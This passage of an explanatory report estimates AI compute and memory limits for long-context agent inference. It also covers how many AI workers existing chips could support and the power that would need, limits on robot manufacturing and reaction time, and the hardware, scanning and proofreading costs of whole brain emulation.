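The context is all the text a model takes into account, including its instructions, documents and earlier conversation. An agent's context grows as it works because it adds the files it opens and the results of its tools. The amount of arithmetic needed for attention grows with the square of the context's length. At 25,000 tokens, a rack has enough computing power for about 130 users instead of 869.

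Long contexts also fill the memory. The cache for 8,000 tokens takes about 280 MB, so the cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 GB. A rack has 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory. With the model loaded, that leaves room for about 46,000 of the smaller caches but only 2,900 of the larger ones.

Epoch AI applied its model to the 48,000 racks' worth of GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. These Nvidia Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute.

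| Prompt length | Output from all the racks, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times as long reduces output by a factor of 40. The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic for agents, because the calculation treats every prompt as new text. An agent mostly resends the same conversation with a little added, and a provider that has kept the cache doesn't have to process the earlier text again.

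A rough calculation shows how much this helps. At 35 tokens per second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds for each token. The fixed delay takes 5 of them and reading the parameters takes 2.9, at 30 percent of peak memory speed. Reading a 4.5 GB cache takes 0.026 milliseconds per user, so the rack can serve

(28.6 − 5 − 2.9) ÷ 0.026 ≈ 800 users

or 28,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI's figure for 128,000-token prompts works out to only about 10,000 per rack.

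Keeping the caches adds to the demand for memory, which is already scarce. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the capacity of high-bandwidth memory, so providers move some caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and have to bring them back quickly.

Some chips don't use high-bandwidth memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chips, which store data on the processor and can read 150 TB per second, compared with 8 TB per second for each chip in a GB200 rack. But memory on the processor takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip holds little data and a trillion-parameter model has to be spread over many chips.

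### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length. It had no direct measure of demand, so it used several indirect ones.

| Measure of demand | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Google's traffic | 130 million |
| Traffic of all providers | About 560 million |
| Software engineers, if all daily AI users matched heavy users | 200 million to 4 billion |

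Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably counting both prompts and answers. The table splits this total, and the research group Exponential View's estimate for all providers, using an assumed ratio of eight prompt tokens to one answer token. Both totals had grown about tenfold in a year.

The range for software engineers comes from two companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which implies about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI multiplied these daily token counts per person by the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI every day.

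None of these figures is a good measure of demand. Apple's is a spending limit, which many engineers may never reach. Engineers at two of the richest technology companies also probably use more AI than most. Much of Google's traffic is short search summaries, which a small model can write. The total for all providers includes Google, so the two growth rates are not independent.

The tenfold growth is especially hard to interpret because it counts tokens that providers delivered. If capacity for a fixed model grew only 3.4-fold, providers could have delivered ten times as many tokens only by using idle chips, smaller models or more efficient methods. Demand for large models may have grown much more slowly than total tokens delivered, or faster if providers turned customers away.

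With 25,000-token prompts, supply was 6 billion tokens per second. If demand started at 4 billion and both growth rates held, it would overtake supply after

ln(6 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 0.4 years

or about five months. Starting from 200 million, it would take more than three years. With 128,000-token prompts, the higher estimate of demand already exceeds supply eightfold.

### How inference capacity outgrew computing power

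Newer data show faster growth in supply for agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with those sold a year earlier. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while peak computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity.

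Both can be true because they measure different things about the same chips. The agent figure uses an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Its standard task has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and each request adds about 1,000 more, so memory matters a great deal.

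On this index, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips has the same capacity to run agents as eight H200s, although its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. If that advantage were 2.5-fold, adding 40 GB300s to 100 H200s would double peak computing power but multiply the capacity to run agents by 4.2. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, made up half of the world's peak computing power and 73 percent of its capacity to run agents.

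A developer training a larger model gets little of this extra benefit, because training depends more on arithmetic. A service that mainly processes new prompts also gets little of it, although Blackwell chips can speed up that work by using 4-bit arithmetic.

The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. In a test with the newer model Kimi K3, a GB300 system achieved about half the predicted output. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate of 4.6 is still right, but if software for the newest chips is less mature, it is too high.

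Growth in capacity will probably slow. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, and growth in total capacity should move toward that rate. Nvidia's next upgrade, from the GB300 to the VR200, multiplies each chip's capacity by only about 2.2. Even if supply kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would fall behind demand that grew tenfold a year. In the earlier example, this would take about six months instead of five, or more than four years instead of three.

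### Who has to go without?

Several companies limited the use of their models in 2026. Scientific American reports that Anthropic's heaviest users were running out of their allowance within minutes, and that the company made sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic had already lowered a default setting for how its coding agent thinks. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while its coding agent reached four million developers a week.

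Together, these decisions suggest that companies were moving scarce chips to their most valuable uses, though each could have another explanation. Flat-rate pricing may explain Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to give up on video. The decisions also date from the spring, and by November investors were more worried about a surplus.

Prices are mixed evidence on whether there is enough hardware. A new model often costs less per token than its predecessor, and the basic ChatGPT subscription has stayed at $20 a month, although OpenAI now also sells a $200 tier. Companies can cut costs without changing the price. For example, ChatGPT by default routes each question to a model, so an easy question may go to a cheaper one.

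Long agent sessions show most clearly who is priced out. At the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Apple's $300 limit buys about 5 million output tokens, including the cost of the prompts. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second produces about a million in an eight-hour workday, which costs $60 with Opus and $12 with Kimi K2.6. A software company that pays an engineer several hundred dollars a day can easily afford either. But a $20 monthly budget covers only a third of one workday with Opus, and an employer in a country where office workers earn $10 a day would pay more for a day of Kimi than for a worker.

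People who can't afford the best model can usually get similar performance later. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. In May 2026, it estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months. A hardware shortage would therefore mostly delay access for these users, as long as their work can wait and doesn't require the newest model.

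Customers also compete with the developers' own staff for computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If that use is worth more to OpenAI than outside sales, customers could face limits even while total capacity grows quickly.

### How many AI workers could today's chips support?

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, describes the usual way to estimate how many AI systems can run, which is to divide the available compute by the compute one system needs. The table shows the results for agents based on a leading model in late 2026. A full-time AI worker here means 40 working hours a week.

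| Assumption | With 25,000-token prompts | With 128,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 | 6 billion tokens/s | 500 million tokens/s |
| Capacity has since tripled | 18 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Blackwell provides 73% of the total | 25 billion | 2.1 billion |
| A leading model costs four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6 | 6.2 billion | 510 million |
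| Agents get 20% of the chips | 1.2 billion | 100 million |
| Each agent writes 35 tokens per second | 35 million agents | 2.9 million agents |
| Agents work 168 hours a week | 150 million workers | 12 million workers |

The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so the range runs from about a tenth of that workforce to slightly more than all of it.

The fourfold cost is a guess based on prices. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5 as Kimi's developer charged for K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit, which leaves a ratio of 3.75. The best models of late 2026 may cost more to run. The 20 percent share for paid inference comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which describes it as a conservative assumption. Research, training and other services use the rest.

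Li and Bye count the chips that could be built with projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. They estimate that if all of those chips ran agents on top models, the agents could match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers. If all the chips in the table ran agents, the range would be 60 to 740 million. The ranges are similar even though Li and Bye include hardware that hasn't been built yet, so the upper figure in the table is probably too high. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they estimate 1.9 billion agents, enough to match the hours of 8 billion people.

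The number of tokens needed for a day's work is at least as uncertain as the hardware. The table implies a million output tokens per workday. The research tasks behind the earlier estimate for OpenAI used about half as many, which would double the number of workers. An engineer who spent all of Apple's allowance on Opus would use five times as many, which would reduce the range to between 2 and 30 million workers.

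The estimate also counts hours rather than useful work. An agent that fails half its tasks does much less useful work than you would expect from its hours, although it may work faster than a person. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel mainly gets work done faster and helps much less with problems that one agent can't solve.

There may not be enough paid work for all these agents. At current prices, Li and Bye calculate that 20 percent of the chips built through 2027 would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would probably have to fall to keep the chips in use, which would help the users who are priced out now but make the chips harder to pay for.

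### The electricity for a billion AI workers

The same figures give a rough estimate of the energy mass adoption would need. At about 2,000 watts per chip, a 72-chip rack draws 144 kilowatts. It can run about 890 agents on a leading model with 25,000-token prompts, or 74 with 128,000-token prompts. Each agent uses about 160 watts with the shorter prompts and 1,900 with the longer ones.

Matching the hours of a billion full-time workers would take 238 million agents running day and night. With the shorter prompts, they would need about 38 GW, roughly the output of 38 large nuclear reactors. With the longer prompts, they would need about 460 GW, close to the average combined output of all US power plants and about an eighth of the world's electricity use.

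Caching could reduce the higher figure to about 170 GW, since it lets a rack generate nearly three times as much output with long contexts. More efficient chips would reduce it further. An Artificial Analysis benchmark replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt at a given speed. NVIDIA claims that on this benchmark its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. Li's index implies a smaller gain of about fourfold per watt, since it puts the gain at eightfold per chip and a GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200.

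The power would also have to be available where the chips are. World electricity generation has never grown by much more than 1,500 terawatt-hours in a year, which is about 170 GW of average power. Even with caching, a billion AI workers with long contexts would need all the growth from a record year, and homes, factories and electric cars would be competing for the same supply. With short contexts, they would need less than a quarter of that growth, which developers could probably build over several years.

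## Which capabilities need machines other than data centers?

Some capabilities need physical equipment that more data centers can't replace. A general-purpose robot needs motors, gears and hands as well as a model to control them. Whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a particular brain, first needs microscopes that can map that brain.

Robots also need better software. Epoch AI finds that most demonstrations show robots trained for specific tasks in specific settings. The main obstacle is getting them to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Even if developers solved this, factories would still have to build the robots.

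### How fast could factories make robots?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots a year factories could be making by the end of 2030. It assumes that a breakthrough creates almost unlimited demand for robots at the end of 2027 and that people still run the factories.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
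|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

The humanoid robot trend is a poor guide because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at how much faster other industries grew after demand suddenly rose.

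| Industry | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
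| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

They consider accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 the most relevant. If factories make 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 and production is growing 2.5-fold a year, an acceleration in that range would raise growth to 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, factories would be making about 9 to 33 million humanoids a year, close to the 10 to 30 million that Denain and Rivière give.

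Their final estimate is lower because new factories and parts take time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they expect a robot factory built urgently in China to take six to nine months. A new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more, about as long as a large data center, though converting a car plant can take six to ten months.

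Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This assumes that Agility Robotics' factory, which currently makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, will make about 6,000 in the same space, which is reasonable because car factories make a similar number of vehicles per square foot. The estimate that these plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers is less certain. With as many workers per square foot as Agility plans, they would need nearly 800,000.

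Most humanoid robot parts are plentiful, but precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which is enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if no other industry bought any.

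Reducers need far less precision than computer chips and don't have to be made in clean rooms, so suppliers can expand. Denain and Rivière think output could at least quadruple by 2030, and grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. The larger increase would support 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year.

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is much more optimistic. He thinks that converting industrial capacity, particularly car factories, could raise production to a billion robots a year within five years. He bases this on the weight of material the factories handle, and by that measure the estimate is plausible, since a car weighs about as much as 20 humanoids. But if a humanoid needs as much factory space as a car, converting every car plant in the world would yield only about 90 million a year. A billion humanoids would also need 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers.

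Cheap robots also depend on large volumes. Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 percent, starting from $100,000 per robot at 10,000 robots a year. The cost would fall to $10,000 after

ln 10 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 10.3 doublings

or at about 13 million robots a year, above Denain and Rivière's ambitious rate for 2030.

Billions of people do physical work, so even making 10 million humanoid robots a year would replace only a small part of the world's manual labor. According to Epoch AI, robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people but could work 20 hours a day. At that rate, 140 hours a week, a robot would do the work of 0.35 to 1.2 full-time workers, and each year's production would add the equivalent of 3.5 to 12 million workers.

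### Hands, joints and batteries

A robot's body also limits which jobs it can do. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand. If other manufacturers adopted such complex hands, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, including very small ones, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of those. Warehouse work and light manufacturing need less dexterity, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

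Cameras can't fully replace a sense of touch, because the hand often hides the point where it meets the object. A robot threading a cable behind a panel has to feel whether the cable has caught or started to slip. Torque sensors in the joints measure the overall force on a limb, but they can't locate the contact on a fingertip. Skin-like sensors can, but they have to survive constant rubbing and knocks.

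A 50-to-1 reducer multiplies a motor's torque by about 50, but it also multiplies the motor's resistance to sudden movement, as felt at the joint, by 50², or 2,500. A robot arm with this reducer therefore gives way less easily when it bumps into a person than an arm with a lower ratio.

Batteries limit how long a robot can work. A humanoid robot that carries a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and uses 400 watts to move could work for five hours, or 3.8 hours if the battery also powers a 130-watt computer. Swapping batteries avoids most of the time lost to recharging. Supply is unlikely to be a problem, since factories make 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries each year, and 10 million such batteries would use 1 percent of that.

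### How quickly can a robot react?

Many robots now run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia study, calculates the delay before each decision by adding up the time each step takes. As in a data center rack, a step takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is slower.

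Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, uses low-power memory that supplies about 270 GB per second, compared with 8,000 GB per second for its B100 data center chip. Jetson Thor therefore spends longer moving data than doing arithmetic at every stage, so the delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the memory bandwidth.

The robot model π<sub>0</sub> has 2.7 billion parameters of 2 bytes each. Thor reads the 2.4 billion that process images and language once per decision, and the 0.3 billion that produce the movements ten times, because the model refines its plan in ten steps. The minimum delay is

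(2.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 × 10) GB ÷ 270 GB/s = 40 milliseconds

The table applies the same calculation to larger versions of π<sub>0</sub>. The full estimates by Jiang and colleagues are longer because they include other data, such as intermediate results.

| Parameters | Parameter data read per decision | Minimum delay | Full estimate | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 10.8 GB | 40 ms | 53 ms | 19 |
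| 9.1 billion | 45 GB | 167 ms | 256 ms | 3.9 |
| 16.7 billion | 86 GB | 317 ms | 476 ms | 2.1 |
| 81.3 billion | Does not fit in Thor's 128 GB | | | |

Jiang and colleagues consider 10 decisions per second acceptable and 100 high performance, based on cameras that take 24 to 60 pictures per second. The smallest model meets the lower standard, but the one with 9.1 billion parameters doesn't. This matters because larger models tend to do tasks more accurately.

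These estimates assume nearly perfect software, and measured delays can be much longer. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured 405 milliseconds on Thor for π<sub>0.5</sub>, a newer model in the same family, while *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) measured 127 milliseconds. Different software and settings probably explain most of the gap. A dropped cup falls 8 centimeters in 127 milliseconds and 80 centimeters in 405, so better software could give the robot a chance of catching it.

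Faster arithmetic alone would not help much. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimated a minimum delay for its model of 340 milliseconds on Thor and 108 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, the RTX 5090. By its figures, Thor has slightly more computing power than the card but less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth. The card can also use up to 575 watts, over four times as much as Thor, which would drain a robot's battery quickly.

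Planning several movements at once keeps a robot from pausing while it computes. In *VLA-HWBench*, π<sub>0.5</sub> planned 50 movements in each calculation, an average of one every 8 milliseconds, and the test robot needed one every 50 milliseconds. But a robot that carries out the whole plan before looking again can't respond to changes for 2.5 seconds. *CT-VAM* (2026) describes a small model that starts the next calculation while the robot is still moving. Each calculation takes 201 milliseconds on a less powerful Jetson computer, but the model supports almost 20 movements per second, although the robot always acts on a slightly old picture.

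Another approach is to separate fast control from slower reasoning. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) produces 19.7 movement commands per second for a drone and describes the scene in words about six times per second. *TurboVLA* (2026) uses a model that needs less than 1 GB of memory and runs 32 times per second on a desktop graphics card. Such models suit reflexes and familiar tasks, but a robot in an unfamiliar house may still need a larger model to work out what to do.

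Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, so the computer has less data to read. In principle this saves time and energy, but *LoopQ* (2026) measured power over complete runs of simulated robot tasks and found that quantization never lowered the energy used on Thor.

The robot can also send its images to a more powerful computer. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a B100 could return π<sub>0</sub>'s decision in 8 milliseconds over the latest Wi-Fi and 28 over 5G, compared with 53 on the robot. It would take 273 milliseconds over 4G to a distant data center. A remote computer therefore works well in a factory with a reliable network, but a robot carrying a hot pan needs to stay safe if the connection fails.

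Remote control also adds to the demand for data center chips. A B100 can run the 81-billion-parameter model 9.6 times per second, just below the 10 that Jiang and colleagues consider acceptable. If 10 million robots each used one B100, they would need about 17.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the AI chips sold through 2025. Sharing chips between robots or using the large model only for difficult decisions would reduce this demand.

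### The computer for a brain emulation is closer than the map

A whole brain emulation would behave like the original brain because it reproduces the same internal causes. An accurate emulation would have a childhood memory that the person never recorded in their diary. A chatbot trained on the diary might imitate the person's style, but it would have to invent the memory.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) was the first detailed roadmap. Their estimates of the computing power needed ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. They expected ordinary progress in the industry to provide the hardware for emulation at the level of individual neurons and synapses. According to a passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, they thought automating the scanning would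 be harder, and working out how each cell functions would need a research push.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) estimates that fairly simple models of a mouse's 70 million neurons need about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Nvidia H100 chip is fast enough, but holding the data would take four to seven of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Simulating a human brain would need a cluster close in size to xAI's Colossus. Memory and the links between chips are likely to limit these simulations more than arithmetic speed does.

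One team has already run a human-scale model of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times more slowly than a real brain. Its connections were based on brain scans that average over 3-millimeter cubes, so it didn't reproduce any individual's wiring. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a smaller model of a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses.

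Mapping that wiring requires cutting a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them and tracing every cell. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. With a brain volume of 1.2 million cubic millimeters, each would have to scan

1,200,000 ÷ (30,000 × 10) = 4 cubic millimeters a year

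The largest human sample mapped at this level of detail is about 1 cubic millimeter. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them.

Checking the traced cells, called proofreading, would also be expensive. Correcting one complex mouse neuron costs about $400 in labor. At that price, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $34 trillion. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, reportedly speeds up proofreading 84-fold. If the cost fell by as much, the total would be about $410 billion. Many human neurons are simpler than the mouse neurons behind the $400 figure and may cost less to correct, but the 84-fold gain comes from high-quality mouse images and may not hold for other data.

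A map of the connections also doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to the others. Measuring this requires recordings from a living brain, and no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see individual signals. In mice, researchers can record about a million cells, or roughly 1 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of a human brain may never be possible, so researchers would have to infer each cell's behavior from its structure. They propose learning to do this in worms, fish and flies first.

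Scanning and recording are therefore further from ready than computing, at least if fairly simple models of neurons are enough. Computing would become the greater obstacle if an emulation needed 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, which would take more than 500 billion supercomputers like El Capitan, one of the world's fastest. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many combinations of these assumptions and found that the technology causing the delay varied. In the model, there was a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

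New projects still have to start by collecting data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A model trained to predict brain activity also might not be an emulation, because it could predict well without working the way the brain does.

### Could AI shorten the wait?

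Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could make physical production much faster. AI systems would first direct human workers, then run factories staffed by robots, and eventually control tiny machines that build things at very small scales. Forethought expects this to start later than AI's acceleration of its own development and to be slower at first, but the amount of physical labor could ultimately double in days.

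Brain mapping provides some of the best evidence for this view. In International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, the biologist Gerry Rubin recalls that a British laboratory tried to map a worm's 300 or so neurons by computer in the early 1970s. The computers were too weak, so the researchers traced the cells by hand with colored markers. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map with more than 300 million connections. AI did almost all of the reconstruction.

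AI has helped much less with the physical part of the work. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a co-author of the 2025 report, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. If AI did all the proofreading for free, the cost would fall by more than 95 percent, but the 20 microscopes in the plan would still need five years for imaging. The essay's current estimate for the whole project is about five years and $100 million, partly because researchers can enlarge brain tissue with a swelling gel and image it with ordinary light. AI could help invent more methods like this, but someone would still have to test them on real tissue.

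The most extreme forecast for robots comes from a comment on the forum post *Once robots can do physical jobs, how quickly could they become a significant part of the work force?* The commenter guesses that factories would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One argument for this is that better decisions can overcome many bottlenecks, since SpaceX seems to have progressed five times faster than Blue Origin. But SpaceX still took six years from its founding to reach orbit. Going from a million robots to a billion, a thousandfold increase, would take about 4.5 years even at the growth rate of wartime synthetic rubber production.

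Denain and Rivière leave out of their estimates the possibility of robots building more robots, which past industries didn't have. They expect this to matter only after factories have made many capable robots. Their staffing figures suggest that replacing assembly workers would achieve little, since as few as 120,000 people could make 10 million humanoids a year. The larger gains would come from robots that build reducers, gear-cutting machines and new factories. Until there are enough of these robots, AI would have to rely on human workers and existing machines, and could shorten the wait mainly by improving designs and planning.
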